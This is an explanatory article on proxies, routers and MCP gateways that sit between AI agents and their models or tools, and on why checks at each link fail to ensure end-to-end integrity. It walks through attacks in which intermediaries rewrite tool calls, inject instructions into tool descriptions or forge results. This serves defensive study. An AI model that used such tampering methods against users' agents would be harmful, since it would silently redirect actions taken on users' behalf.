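# Unverified proxies and aggregators between AI agents and their tools

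## How agents reach models and tools through intermediaries

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by consulting a language model step by step and letting the model use tools, such as functions that edit files or open tickets in a bug tracker. The model usually runs on the servers of a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and many tools also run on someone else's servers, so much of an agent's work consists of sending and receiving messages over a network. These messages often go through an intermediary, which is any program that receives messages between an agent and a model or tool server and passes them on. People install intermediaries for good reasons, such as reducing costs and improving security. But an intermediary that can read a message can usually rewrite it too, and the agent has no routine way to detect the change.

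### The tool loop

A language model only produces output, so it cannot open a file or contact a website by itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes tool use as a contract in which the application lists the available operations, the model writes a structured request for one of them, and the application's code runs the operation and returns the result. The structured request, called a tool call, names a tool and gives its arguments, such as a weather tool with the argument "Paris".

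OpenAI's *Function calling* breaks the tool-calling exchange between an application and a model into five steps. The application sends the model a prompt and a list of tools. The model returns a tool call, the application executes it, and a second request sends the output back to the model, which then gives either a final answer or another tool call. An agent is essentially this exchange in a loop. Some tools, such as web search, can run on the provider's infrastructure, but Anthropic says the vast majority of tool traffic involves tools that the developer's application executes.

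The model receives a tool's definition, not its code. The definition consists of a name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema (a formal list of the arguments the tool accepts). OpenAI inserts these definitions into the system message, the part of the model's input that normally holds the developer's standing instructions. Anyone who can edit a tool's description can therefore add text to this privileged part of the input.

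In the other direction, the model returns a response, which *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang et al., 2026) writes as a pair *r* = (*x*, *c*), where *x* is the prose that the developer reads and *c* is the structured part that the agent executes. The agent's next action depends on *c*. A coding agent's tools include shell commands and package installation on the developer's own machine, so a tool call runs with the developer's authority, as *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu et al., 2026) points out. The call may also run without anyone reviewing it first. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li et al., 2026) reports that most users of coding agents choose the mode that approves actions automatically.

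### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. A developer can write a tool server once, and any compatible agent can use it. MCP's *Architecture overview* calls the AI application a host. The host creates one client for each server it connects to, and a server may run on the same machine as the agent or remotely over the web. The host merges the tools from all its servers into a single registry for the model.

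An MCP request names a method and its parameters. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a part of the specification, describes the two main methods for working with tools. A client sends `tools/list` to get a server's tool definitions, and `tools/call` to run one tool with the name and arguments it supplies. The server replies to a call with a result, typically text. The list of tools may change, and a server can notify clients when it does. The specification also recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to refuse a tool call.

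A definition for a tool that files bug reports on GitHub, the code-hosting service, might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "create_issue",
  "description": "Open a new issue in a GitHub repository",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "repo":  { "type": "string" },
      "title": { "type": "string" },
      "body":  { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["repo", "title"]
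  }
}
```

### One bug report, two paths

Suppose that a developer asks a coding agent to file an issue about a failing login test. The `create_issue` tool lives on a tool server named "github". The agent needs the model in order to decide what to write and the tool server in order to file it, and it reaches them by separate paths:

```
agent -- router -- model provider
agent -- team proxy -- company gateway -- "github" tool server
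```

The router, which some papers call a "relay", sits between the agent and one or more model providers. On the path to the tools, the team proxy is an aggregator, meaning it presents the tools of several servers as one list. The company gateway also enforces policy, such as access rules, filtering or logging. Each intermediary and the connection leading to it form one hop. Other organisations put the gateway nearest to the agent and the aggregator behind it.

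The agent sends `tools/list` to the team proxy. The proxy forwards the request to the gateway, the gateway forwards it to the "github" server, and the definition of `create_issue` comes back the same way. Suppose the team also uses a second server, "jira", that has its own `create_issue` tool. MCP guarantees unique names only within a single server, so the aggregator has to tell the two tools apart. *Proxy Modes for Agent-Tool Protocols* (Gaikwad, 2026), a draft set of rules for MCP intermediaries, gives the usual solution, which is to put the server's name in front so that the agent sees `github__create_issue` and `jira__create_issue`. This legitimate change means the agent receives something slightly different from what the server published.

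Next the agent sends the developer's prompt and the tool definitions to the router, which forwards them to the model provider. The model's response comes back through the router and contains a call to `github__create_issue` with a repository, a title and a body. The agent turns this into a `tools/call` request. The team proxy strips the prefix, the gateway checks that the developer may file issues and attaches the company's GitHub credential, and the server creates the issue. The result, such as "Issue 412 created", returns to the agent, which sends it through the router to the model along with the conversation so far.

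Four things travel in this exchange. The table gives the origin of each, meaning the party that first produced it.

| What travels | Origin | Who acts on it | Intermediaries on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool definitions | "github" server | the model | company gateway, team proxy, router |
| Requests | the agent | the model provider or the "github" server | router, or team proxy and company gateway |
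| Model responses, with their tool calls | model provider | the agent, then the "github" server | router, then team proxy and company gateway |
| Tool results | "github" server | the model | company gateway, team proxy, router |

Data passing between the tool server and the model crosses all three intermediaries, although neither the agent's path to the model nor its path to the tool server contains more than two. The agent also doesn't produce most of the important content in the requests it sends. Its requests to the model provider include tool definitions and results from the tool server, and its requests to the tool server contain arguments from the model.

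### Why people use intermediaries, and how many do

Routers are attractive for reaching models largely because they are convenient. A router gives the agent a single address and a single key for many providers, and an unmodified agent can switch provider by changing only the address. Xie and colleagues describe how the router checks who is calling, picks a provider account from a pool, attaches that account's credential, forwards the request, and records usage for billing. If one account fails or reaches its limit, the router can try another. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists lower prices, easier payment and access to models unavailable in the user's region as further motives for individuals. Price cannot be the only motive, however, because ten of the 20 services in the paper's non-random sample charged the official price or more.

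On the tool path, the reasons for using an intermediary are more organisational. An aggregator spares each developer from configuring a dozen servers. It can also keep the list of tools short, which is useful because OpenAI bills tool definitions as input and suggests making fewer than 20 functions available at the start of a turn. A gateway gives the company one place to decide who may use which tool and to log what happened. It can also hold the credentials. In the example, the developer's laptop never contains the company's GitHub credential, and Gaikwad's draft recommends this arrangement as the default. A company that removed its gateway to have fewer intermediaries would have to hand out these credentials, which would not clearly improve security.

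Luo and colleagues examined the 60 most-used applications on OpenRouter, a large commercial router, and found 25 interactive agents or front ends to which a custom model address could apply. Of those, 23 (92%) accepted either the user's own key or a custom address. The paper's abstract gives the figure as "roughly 88%" of mainstream agents, so the counts are safer to quote. They show what the software permits, not how many people use an intermediary. An application that accepts the user's own key may also use it to contact the provider directly, without a router. The sample probably leans towards applications that work with routers, since it was drawn from a router's own customers.

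Fu and colleagues report more than 240 million downloads of the packaged version of LiteLLM, the dominant open-source router, and more than 400 models from over 60 providers on OpenRouter. Model Context Protocol's release announcement (2026) reports close to half a billion downloads a month for its main software kits, and Anthropic, in *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), counts over 950 servers in its directory. Downloads are a loose measure of use because automated builds fetch the same package repeatedly, and an MCP download doesn't show whether an intermediary stands in front of the server.

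There is less evidence about MCP intermediaries. Gaikwad surveyed twelve implementations in early 2026 and regards that number as a lower bound. Most connect clients directly to tool servers. One design is meant for stacking intermediaries, but Gaikwad found only a partial implementation of it. Chains can still form unplanned, because a server's operator may put an intermediary in front of the server without telling clients. Clients then treat the intermediary as the server itself. Our developer may well know about the team proxy but not the gateway.

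### Where encryption stops

Nearly all of this traffic is encrypted with Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind "https" addresses. TLS lets a client check that it has reached the holder of a particular domain name, hides messages from anyone watching the network, and exposes any alteration on the way. These protections cover a single connection between two programs. When an agent uses a router, the agent's TLS connection ends there. The router decrypts the message, works on the plaintext (the unencrypted content), and opens a separate TLS connection to the provider.

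Xie and colleagues note that the router therefore holds the full prompt, response, and every tool input and output for the duration of each request, as part of normal operation. Someone reading the same traffic from the network would have to break the encryption or forge a certificate. Luo and colleagues stress that the router has access because the user configured it that way. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats routers as proxies with full plaintext access to every message that passes through them.

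The tool path works the same way. Filing one issue in the example takes five encrypted connections (two on the model path and three on the tool path), and the content is unencrypted at the router, the team proxy and the gateway. The July 2026 version of MCP puts the method and the tool name in separate headers, so that a gateway can route and authorise a request without parsing its body. Those headers also travel inside the TLS connection, so an intermediary must decrypt the stream to read them, as Gaikwad's draft makes clear. An intermediary that forwards the stream without decrypting it can still block or allow a connection, but it cannot distinguish a `tools/list` from a `tools/call` or rename a tool.

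Wu and colleagues note that a relay's customers can inspect the answers and their account records, but usually not what the relay forwards to the provider. If several intermediaries handle a request, customers may see a fault in the final response without being able to tell which intermediary caused it.

### Hashes, signatures and authentication codes

Cryptography does offer ways of detecting changes to a message across several connections, and almost all of them build on three tools.

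A cryptographic hash function, such as SHA-256, turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length. The same input always gives the same hash, changing a single character gives a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs that share a hash. An agent that stored the hash of the `create_issue` definition last week can therefore check whether the definition has changed since. It can't determine from the hash whether the change was harmful, because reordering two fields also changes the hash, just as inserting a malicious instruction does. Computing a hash requires no secret, so if the hash arrives with the definition, an intermediary can change the definition and send a new hash to match.

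Digital signatures add a secret, the private key that the signer uses to sign a message. The signer publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signature. The standard security requirement, which Xie and colleagues adopt, is that an attacker who can obtain signatures on messages of its choice still cannot produce a valid signature on a new one. If the "github" server signed its tool definition, the agent could check the signature after the definition had passed through the gateway and the team proxy, without trusting either. But the agent would need to know the server's real public key, and a signature that covers the tool's name would fail once the team proxy added its prefix.

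A message authentication code does a similar job with one key that both parties share. The sender computes a short tag from the key and the message, and the receiver recomputes the tag and compares the two. HMAC, the usual form, builds the tag from a hash function. These codes are fast, but anyone who can check a tag can also make one. TLS protects its messages with tags that have the same property, using keys that only the two ends of a connection share. The team proxy shares one set of keys with the agent and another with the gateway, so it can verify a tool result from the gateway, change "Issue 412" to "Issue 413", and send it to the agent with a new, valid tag.

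TLS does not provide end-to-end integrity here. End-to-end integrity lets the receiver check that content is what its origin produced, whatever it passed through. On the model path, Liu and colleagues found in April 2026 that no provider enforced cryptographic integrity between the client and the model.

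## Permitted changes and tampering

If any change to a message counted as tampering, nearly every intermediary in use would be tampering. The team proxy changes the tool name `create_issue`, published by the "github" server, to `github__create_issue`, as the developer wants. An agent that rejected every message differing from what its origin produced could not use this proxy. Routers routinely make smaller changes. Luo and colleagues list reordered fields, normalised whitespace and reassembled streams among the ordinary effects of passing along a model's response.

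### What counts as tampering

Tampering is a change to content that neither its origin nor the user authorized. Besides editing text, an intermediary can change content by dropping a tool from a list, inserting one, replaying an old result, or delivering a tool call to a different server from the one the agent addressed. "The user" is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts, so a company that deploys a coding agent can authorize changes that its developers never hear about. The authorization has to cover the change itself, so allowing a gateway onto the path does not authorize everything the gateway can do there.

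The rule has a precedent on the web. Around 2001, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols, debated web proxies that would translate pages, scan them for viruses or insert regional information. *IAB Architectural and Policy Considerations for Open Pluggable Edge Services* (Floyd and Daigle, 2002) recommended that either the content provider or the client explicitly authorise any such service. The IETF's *Open Pluggable Edge Services (OPES) Treatment of IAB Considerations* records the formal requirement that followed.

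Floyd and Daigle considered this consent necessary but not enough. They imagine a user whose authorized virus scanner rejects a paper about viruses by the security researcher Steve Bellovin. The user sees the same rejection whether the paper contains a virus, the scanner has mistaken a discussion of viruses for an actual virus, or someone has hacked the scanner to reject everything Bellovin writes. The mistake would be a fault in a service the user asked for, but the hack would be tampering, because nobody agreed to it.

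Comparing a message before and after it passes through an intermediary is not enough to establish tampering, because whether a change was permitted depends on a configuration file, a contract, or an unwritten understanding. The definition is also only loosely related to harm. It includes a well-meant edit that nobody requested but excludes a malicious description published by a tool server, because the server is the origin of that description.

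### What each kind of intermediary may alter

Gaikwad's Internet-Draft of August 2026 is an attempt to write down such permissions for MCP. It is a first version by a single author, and under the IETF's standard notice it may be cited only as work in progress. The draft sorts intermediaries into seven modes according to whether they can interpret the protocol, who deploys them, and whether they are visible to the client.

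| Mode | Who deploys it | Does the client know? | What it may alter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relay | client's side | yes | Nothing in the message; it may switch the transport or hold messages during a reconnection |
| Forward | client's side | yes | Tool lists, which it renames, merges, filters and caches |
| Reverse | server's side | no | Tool lists, if it combines servers, and which copy of a server receives a call |
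| Transparent | network operator | no | At level 1, nothing in the body, though it may block requests by their headers; at level 2, metadata, tool lists and message content |
| Sidecar | server's side, beside one server | no | Requests and results, through configured filters; it may not combine servers |
| Federation | anyone | yes | Tool lists that other intermediaries have already composed |
| Conversion | server's side | no | It writes the tool definitions itself, from another kind of interface |

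A relay in Gaikwad's sense must forward every message without modification. The papers about the model path use the term much more broadly, to mean a router.

Knowing who deployed an intermediary helps identify who could have authorized its changes. A forward proxy normally acts for the user, and a reverse proxy, sidecar or converter normally acts for the operator of the tool server. A transparent intermediary is harder to classify because the network operator may be neither the user nor the tool server's operator. To read message bodies, it must present a certificate that the client's machine trusts, and companies usually arrange this by installing their own certificate authority on staff computers. In that case, the employer also counts as the user under the definition. On a network run by anyone else, the changes may be unauthorized.

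The team proxy in the running example works in forward mode. To list tools, it collects them from all healthy servers, adds the prefixes, removes those the caller may not use, and hides more if the operator wants a short list. When a call arrives, it splits the name at the first double underscore, uses the left part to pick the server, and forwards the right part as the tool's name. A server's identifier therefore must not contain a double underscore. This flaw in the draft became apparent only when Gaikwad implemented it.

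A proxy that renames a tool in the request body must also edit the header that repeats the name. Under Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), a server must reject a request whose header and body don't match. This rule stops a gateway from approving one tool while the server runs another. A proxy can still change both consistently, which honest renaming requires.

Prefixing is one of four ways the draft allows a proxy to handle two tools with the same name. Under the "priority" strategy, the proxy keeps the tool from the highest-ranked server, discards the other and writes a log entry. If our team had ranked "jira" above "github", the agent would see a single `create_issue` and would file the bug in the wrong tracker. Administrators can also set every conflicting name by hand. The fourth option is to let the proxy forward the first match, but the draft advises against this in production.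 The Model Context Protocol's own specification only recommends that aggregators distinguish the tools somehow.

Many aggregators go further and withhold most of the tool list. *GatewayBench* (2026) distinguishes "flattened" gateways, which show the agent every tool at once, from "hierarchical" ones, which provide special tools for finding the others. Aggregators withhold tools largely to reduce cost. StackOne, a vendor, says the GitHub server's 94 tool definitions take up about 17,600 tokens (the word fragments that models read and providers bill for) on every turn. Withholding tools can also improve accuracy, since a larger catalogue gives the model more tools to confuse, as *MCP Server Architecture Patterns for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026) points out. MCPProxy serves a search tool by default, according to its *routing modes* documentation. Its agents therefore start from a list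 that no upstream server published, even if every definition they later retrieve is intact.

Conversion is hard to fit into the definition for a different reason. A converter takes an ordinary web interface, generates tool schemas from its formal specification, and should, according to the draft, write descriptions suited to a language model. The company that owns the interface never wrote a tool description, so the converter creates that text rather than altering it. But the client treats the converter as the tool server and has no indication that a third program wrote the descriptions its model reads.

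Most modes may add what the draft calls a policy layer, a chain of filters that can each pass, change or reject a message in either direction. The draft's examples include redacting personal data and checking a tool's arguments. This leaves a larger gap in the scheme, because a client could infer from forward mode that tools will be renamed, but not whether the proxy edits results.

### Twelve implementations and no common vocabulary

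Gaikwad surveyed twelve intermediaries using public documentation and source code, and found that no two were interchangeable. Replacing one with another always meant reconfiguring the client or the server. Each had its own rules for name collisions, sessions, authentication, merging lists and handling failures. Each fitted at most two of the seven modes, and none had documentation that named the mode it followed.

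Some of these findings are more informative than others. No product could have declared a mode because, as Gaikwad acknowledges, the vocabulary did not exist. The figure of two modes rests on one person's judgement of which mode each product best illustrates. Four products illustrate forward mode, for instance, and none illustrates sidecar. The twelve products are also a convenience sample. The most useful finding is that the products are not interchangeable, and further examples are easy to find. *mcp-proxy*, an open-source aggregator, separates server and tool names with a slash in its quick-start configuration, whereas Gaikwad requires a double underscore on the grounds that model interfaces do not accept slashes in tool names. An agent that had stored a list of approved tools under one convention would recognise none of them under the other.

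GitHub's *MCP Gateway Specification* and Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025) both define how these intermediaries should behave, so the draft's claim that no specification does is a little too strong. However, each is a draft from one vendor, and they don't supply a shared vocabulary. GitHub describes its gateway as a "transparent proxy service" and lists protocol translation among its functions, while Gaikwad uses "transparent" for an intermediary that the client doesn't know is there.

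### Permission to read and permission to rewrite

Luo and colleagues distinguish permission to read traffic from permission to change it. A user who configures a router permits it to read the traffic, because it cannot forward a request without knowing which model the request is for, but does not permit it to alter what the agent executes. In their notation, the agent ought to run the structured part *c* of a response only if auth<sub>S</sub>(*c*) = 1, meaning that the model *S* produced it. On a direct connection this holds without any check, because there is no intermediary. With a router on the path, the agent still runs whatever it receives, including any substitute *c*′ in the right format. They call this a "silent trust expansion", in which permission to read turns into permission to rewrite.

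That last step is imprecise, because the router's ability expands while the user's permission stays the same. The difference matters because a rewritten tool call is tampering only if the user has not permitted the rewriting. The claim that users *never* authorize changes to executed content is also an assumption that was not checked with users. It is plausible for a router that someone picked because it was cheap, but wrong for some gateways on the tool path that advertise altering calls as a feature. The documentation for *mcp-proxy* shows how to force the argument `dry_run = true` onto every call to a tool named `dangerous_op`, overwriting whatever the model wrote. An operator might well want this so that the agent can only rehearse a risky action, though the agent may report that it has carried out the action. Changing `true` to `false` in the same three lines of configuration would turn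 rehearsals into real actions.

The web once had a way for servers to refuse changes by proxies and for clients to learn of changes that were made. Proxies that converted images to save space had caused trouble for medical imaging, which needs exact copies. Reschke (2014) quotes draft HTTP rules, then under discussion, that let a server label a response `no-transform`. Proxies then had to leave its payload alone, and a proxy that did transform a payload had to attach a warning. API Stylebook's *203 Non-Authoritative Information* defines a status code for telling the client that a proxy modified the content. These protections depended on proxies following the rules, since a dishonest proxy could ignore them and strip the labels.

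*Streamable HTTP* neither mentions these labels nor replaces them. The closest equivalent in MCP covers storage. McCaffrey (2026) proposed two fields that a server attaches to its tool list, and both are now in the protocol. Under Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026), `ttlMs` sets how long a copy counts as fresh, and `cacheScope` determines who may share it. If the "github" server marks its list "public", any gateway may store the list and serve it to any user. If it marks the list "private", the gateway must not share the copy between callers with different access rights. An agent that receives a four-minute-old list with a five-minute lifetime is therefore using an old copy with the origin's permission. The server has no comparable field to permit a new name or forbid a new description.

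Kamp, a FreeBSD developer, objected to the idea of a transforming proxy, arguing that a program that modifies content is providing a translation, filtering or censorship service and should answer as a server in its own right. MCP fits this view quite well, because aggregators already look like servers to their clients. But the team proxy would then be the origin of everything it publishes, so by definition it could not tamper with any of it, and the developer using it would still want to know what the "github" server had written.

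### Five hard cases

**Redacting a secret.** Suppose a tool result contains a database password and the company gateway removes it. The company can authorize this as the user, and so can the tool server's operator by running a sidecar. If the gateway leaves a visible "[REDACTED]", the agent can detect that something is missing. If the gateway deletes the whole line, the agent may write a configuration file that treats the database as having no password. Gaikwad's draft requires a record for auditors but no notice to the agent.

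A user can authorize an aggregator to shorten tool descriptions to save tokens, or the tool server can publish shorter versions itself. But permission to "shorten" is vague. If the aggregator cuts the only sentence saying that a repository's issues are public, the user could reasonably say they never agreed to that. The agent has no way to notice the omission, because the shortened description is still well formed. Hiding whole tools behind a search function is easier to defend because it can leave the wording of each definition unchanged.

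A router that **switches to a cheaper model** changes the agent's request, which named a different model, though it may pass on the cheaper model's response unaltered. Only the user can authorize this change, for example by choosing a service that advertises automatic model selection. The provider of the expensive model may never learn of the request. The response may include the name of the model that wrote it, but the router can change that too.

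**Failing over to another server.** Gaikwad's draft says that if the server a tool call needs is down, the intermediary must return an error and must not silently redirect the call unless failover has been explicitly configured. An operator that runs two identical copies of a server can authorize switching between them, and the agent loses nothing. But if the call moves from the company's main GitHub server to a separate backup, "Issue 412 created" may refer to an issue that the developer cannot find. The draft does not require the intermediary to tell the agent when a configured failover happens, and its recommended hop records name the intermediaries on the path but not the server that answered. *mcp-proxy* supports failover and can also copy a share of the traffic to a second server, which for `create_issue` could create duplicate issues that the agent is never told about.

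**Adding a safety warning.** The gateway might append "Never include passwords in the body" to the description of `create_issue`. This is a permitted change if the company configured it, but tampering if a commercial router does it unasked, however sensible the advice. An exception for good intentions would require the agent to judge the intentions behind text it cannot trace. The model reads the added sentence as part of the tool server's own description, and it would read an attacker's sentence the same way. The company could avoid the ambiguity by putting its warning in the agent's standing instructions, where it would appear as the company's own text.

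## Why checking each link does not check the whole path

An agent cannot trace a sentence in a tool description back to whoever wrote it. A company might hope that this doesn't matter as long as every connection is secure. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. TLS encrypts and authenticates every connection between the agent and the tool server.
2. Each party on the path trusts its immediate neighbour.
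3. Therefore, the agent can trust what arrives.

Both premises can be true. In the running example, the developer has good reason to trust the team proxy, the team has good reason to trust the company gateway, and the company chose the "github" server deliberately. But the conclusion doesn't follow without a further premise, which people rarely state: if A trusts B and B trusts C, then A trusts C.

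### The missing premise

Christianson and Harbison (1997), in *Why isn't trust transitive?*, argue against assuming that if A trusts B and B trusts C, then A trusts C. If that were true, B could add to A's list of trusted parties without A's consent, and sometimes without A's knowledge.

*Living in an Impossible World* (Christianson, 2013) gives an example. Bob trusts Carol to service his car, and Alice trusts Bob to recommend a garage. Bob recommends Carol, who has always done excellent work for him. But Carol does so because she would like to go out with him, and Alice gets a worse deal. Bob was honest, and he was right to trust Carol with his own car. Alice mistook his sincere recommendation for a guarantee of Carol's work.

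The team proxy is in Bob's position. The agent trusts it to deliver tool definitions with the right prefixes, and it may do this perfectly. But the proxy can verify only that a definition arrived over an authenticated connection from the gateway, not what the gateway, or anything behind the gateway, did to it beforehand.

Christianson separates trust from reliance, which does pass along a chain. If Alice relies on Bob and Bob relies on Carol, then Alice relies on Carol, whether she knows it or not. But Alice need not trust Carol if she can check the result herself, for example by verifying a digital signature that Carol could not have produced. An agent likewise relies on every intermediary on its path. A better design can't remove that reliance without removing intermediaries, but it can let the agent check their work.

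Stronger evidence about each neighbour is still not enough to verify the whole path. Some processors can issue an attestation, a signed statement about which program is running on them. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of such hardware, notes that current schemes mostly let one party check one other. If A has verified B and B has verified C, whether the user can trust C still depends on what the attestations cover and whether anyone authorised B to attest for others.

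### The end-to-end argument

Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984), in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, describe a network at M.I.T. where this problem arose without an attacker. Gateways connected several local networks, and each hop used a checksum, a short value computed from the data, to catch transmission errors. The checksums did not protect data held in a gateway's memory, but programmers assumed because of them that the network was reliable. One gateway developed a fault that swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes it copied from its input to its output. An operating system's source files passed through it repeatedly, and their owners had to correct the damage by comparing the files with old listings by hand.

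Saltzer and colleagues conclude that only the programs at the two ends can fully guarantee that a file arrives intact. They propose that the receiving program read the finished file back from its disk, compute a checksum and return it for comparison with the original. This one check covers the disks, memory, software and network because it compares the finished file with the original, whatever happened in between. They apply the same reasoning to encryption. If the network encrypts the data, the application must trust the network with the keys, the data is exposed once it reaches the target machine, and the application still has to check that the message is authentic.

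"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" also discusses acknowledgements. The ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, told senders when a message had reached its destination. This was of little use to applications, which needed to know whether the other machine had *acted* on the message, and only the application there could tell them. An agent that reads "Issue 412 created" has the same need. Those words confirm the issue's existence only if the "github" server wrote them, and the team proxy could have written them just as easily.

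Link checks are still useful. Saltzer and colleagues say that reliability measures inside a network can greatly improve performance by reducing retries, and TLS keeps outsiders away from the agent's traffic. The end-to-end argument is also compatible with keeping intermediaries. In *A critical review of "End-to-end arguments in system design"*, Moors notes that firewalls, caches and similar devices have challenged the argument, and treats trust as an important criterion for deciding whether a function belongs at the ends or along the way. By that criterion, an agent could reasonably leave caching to a gateway but check tool calls itself.

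However, the file-transfer solution doesn't carry over directly. A file should arrive exactly as it left, but an aggregator is allowed to rename tools. The faulty gateway also wasn't trying to evade the check, whereas a malicious one could replace both the data and the checksum.

Dolev and Yao modelled this kind of adversary in *On the Security of Public Key Protocols* (1983). They assumed unbreakable encryption and a "saboteur" who can obtain any message on the network, alter or replay it, and take part in conversations as a legitimate user. In one of their examples, Alice sends Bob a secret encrypted with his public key, and Bob confirms receipt by returning the secret encrypted for the sender. The saboteur intercepts Alice's message, changes the sender's name, which is unencrypted, to his own, and forwards it. Bob then returns the secret encrypted for the saboteur, who can read it. Putting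 the sender's name inside the encryption fixes the protocol, but adding another layer of encryption to the fixed version makes it breakable again.

Dolev and Yao were concerned with leaked secrets rather than altered tool calls, but the attacker has the same powers in both cases. Luo and colleagues place the router in the attacker's position, between the model and the agent. Getting the plaintext is easier for the router than for the saboteur, who has to trick Bob into revealing it, because the router receives it as part of normal service.

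### A valid signature on an altered call

In the notation of Luo and colleagues, the agent computes exec(*c*) without testing whether auth<sub>S</sub>(*c*) = 1, that is, whether model *S* produced *c*. An attack succeeds if

exec(*c*′) ≠ exec(*c*) and view(*r*′) ≈ view(*r*),

where *c*′ is the altered call, *r*′ is the altered response, and view(·) is everything the developer inspects afterwards. The agent does something different, but the record looks much the same. TLS on every hop does not add the missing test.

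A company might try to close the gap by having its gateway sign each tool call. Suppose that the model writes a call to file the login bug in `acme/auth`, a private repository, and that the router changes the repository to `acme/website`, which is public:

```
model writes              repo: acme/auth
router changes it to      repo: acme/website
agent sends               repo: acme/website
team proxy forwards       repo: acme/website
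company gateway signs     repo: acme/website
"github" server           signature valid, issue published
```

The signature is genuine, and the call did not change after the gateway signed it, but the call had already been altered when the gateway received it. Having the agent sign its own requests would not help, because it would sign `acme/website`, the repository the router delivered. To protect the model's choice of repository, someone has to sign it before it reaches the router.

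A signature on a tool call may not cover the call's arguments. LiteLLM's *MCP Zero Trust Auth (JWT Signer)* describes a feature that attaches a signed token, valid for 300 seconds by default, to every outgoing tool call. The token is meant to stop clients from bypassing the gateway, and it suits that purpose well. Its listed contents include the issuer, the user, the intended audience, the expiry time and a scope that normally names the tool, but not a hash of the arguments. The same token would therefore fit a call to `create_issue` with any repository, title or body.

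LiteLLM can also check a token from the company's identity provider and then issue its own, which carries over identity details such as the user's email address. The tool server then has to trust the gateway to identify the user correctly, and the gateway's configuration can override details from the original token. The documentation presents this arrangement as an advantage because the tool server never has to trust the identity provider directly.

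Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, tested a more thorough set of checks. They built a synthetic healthcare workflow on Agent2Agent, a protocol for communication between AI agents. In it, a client's reimbursement request passes through a patient agent and a hospital agent to an insurance agent. Each agent signs its request to the next with its own private key. A separate record, protected by a message authentication code, carries a hash of what the client authorized, including the maximum amount. The system rejected 14 of 15 attacks, such as impersonating a sender, replaying a request and changing the amount without the right key.

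Donno and colleagues then gave the hospital agent the keys that a legitimate participant in this design would hold. The agent changed the maximum from EUR 120 to EUR 9,000, recomputed the hash and the authentication code, and signed a fresh request. Every check passed, including those in the insurance application. They describe this as a limit of the shared-key design, not a failure of the code. A valid authentication code proves that someone with the key produced the record, but not that the record is unchanged since the client's request.

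The experiment shows that adding checks at each hop can leave the problem in place. The full set of checks increased the message from 513 to 3,870 bytes and added about five milliseconds of processing, but the insurer still had no evidence of the original amount except what the hospital could rewrite. The experiment does not measure how often the problem occurs, because the researchers chose the attack and supplied the keys.

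### How the risk grows with each hop

Suppose that each of *n* hops alters content with probability *p*, independently of the others. A single hop leaves the content alone with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them do with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The risk that at least one hop alters the content is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

For illustration, take *p* = 2.1%, the share of routers (9 of 428) that Liu and colleagues observed injecting code into responses.

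| Hops | Risk of at least one alteration | Risk if the agent can detect changes at all hops but one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| 2 | 4.2% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 6.2% | 2.1% |
| 5 | 10.1% | 2.1% |

Data passing between the "github" server and the model crosses three intermediaries, which puts the risk at 6.2%. If the company makes changes at two of them detectable by the agent, the risk falls by about two-thirds, to 2.1%, which is probably worth having. But the agent still can't tell which messages the third intermediary has changed. An end-to-end check would cover all three, and would still cover the whole path if someone added a fourth.

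*Transitive Trust*, a lecture slide from Columbia University, equates the security of a network of trust relationships with that of its weakest link. If the hops are independent, this understates the risk. With risks of 5%, 1% and 1%, the weakest link has a risk of 5%, but the combined risk is 6.9%. The slide is still a good guide to which hop to secure first, because eliminating the risk at the two safer hops would still leave a 5% risk.

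These figures show how risk accumulates and do not estimate the danger to any particular company. The 2.1% describes routers offered to the public, not gateways run by competent security teams. Because it is a share of routers rather than messages, the 6.2% is the chance that a path contains at least one misbehaving intermediary, which could alter one message in a thousand or all of them.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful. If all three intermediaries run the same software, one flaw can expose all of them, and if one company operates all three, one dishonest employee may be enough. In the extreme case, they either all misbehave or all behave, and the total risk is 2.1% instead of 6.2%. Covering two of the three hops would not reduce this risk, because the third misbehaves whenever the others do. Whatever the dependence between the hops, the total lies between 2.1% and 6.3%,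 the sum of the three separate risks.

### Identity and permission are not integrity

Much of the security work on MCP concerns who is making a request and whether they may make it. MCP handles both with OAuth, a standard that lets a program obtain a token granting limited access to a service. Dhamsania (2026) reports in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* that MCP launched in November 2024 with no authorization framework and adopted OAuth in March 2025. Later versions tied tokens to a particular server and required clients to check who had issued them. These protections are useful, but a server can apply all of them to the altered `create_issue` call and find nothing wrong, because the developer is genuine and has permission to file issues in `acme/website`.

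OAuth doesn't fully settle identity on a longer path either. *AIP* (2026), a proposal for agent identity, points out that it authenticates the last hop but keeps no record of the chain of authorization behind it. The "github" server therefore knows that the gateway is calling. How much it knows about the developer depends on how the gateway handles credentials. Gaikwad lists four patterns:

| Pattern | What the intermediary sends to the tool server | What the credential reveals about the developer |
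|---|---|---|
| Credential injection | A credential that the intermediary holds and the client never sees | Usually nothing, if it belongs to the company |
| Token passthrough | The client's own token, unchanged | Whatever the client's token contains |
| Token exchange | A new token for this server, obtained in return for the client's token | Possibly the identity, with narrower permissions |
| Separate credentials per server | A credential from the set kept for that server, which the intermediary renews independently | Usually nothing, if it belongs to the company |

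Injection and separate credentials overlap considerably, and the company gateway in the example could be either. Gaikwad prefers injection and advises against passthrough, except for transparent intermediaries, where the server expects to authenticate the client directly. The choice affects who appears in the server's logs and how much damage a stolen token can do. None of the four patterns shows whether the arguments are the ones the model wrote.

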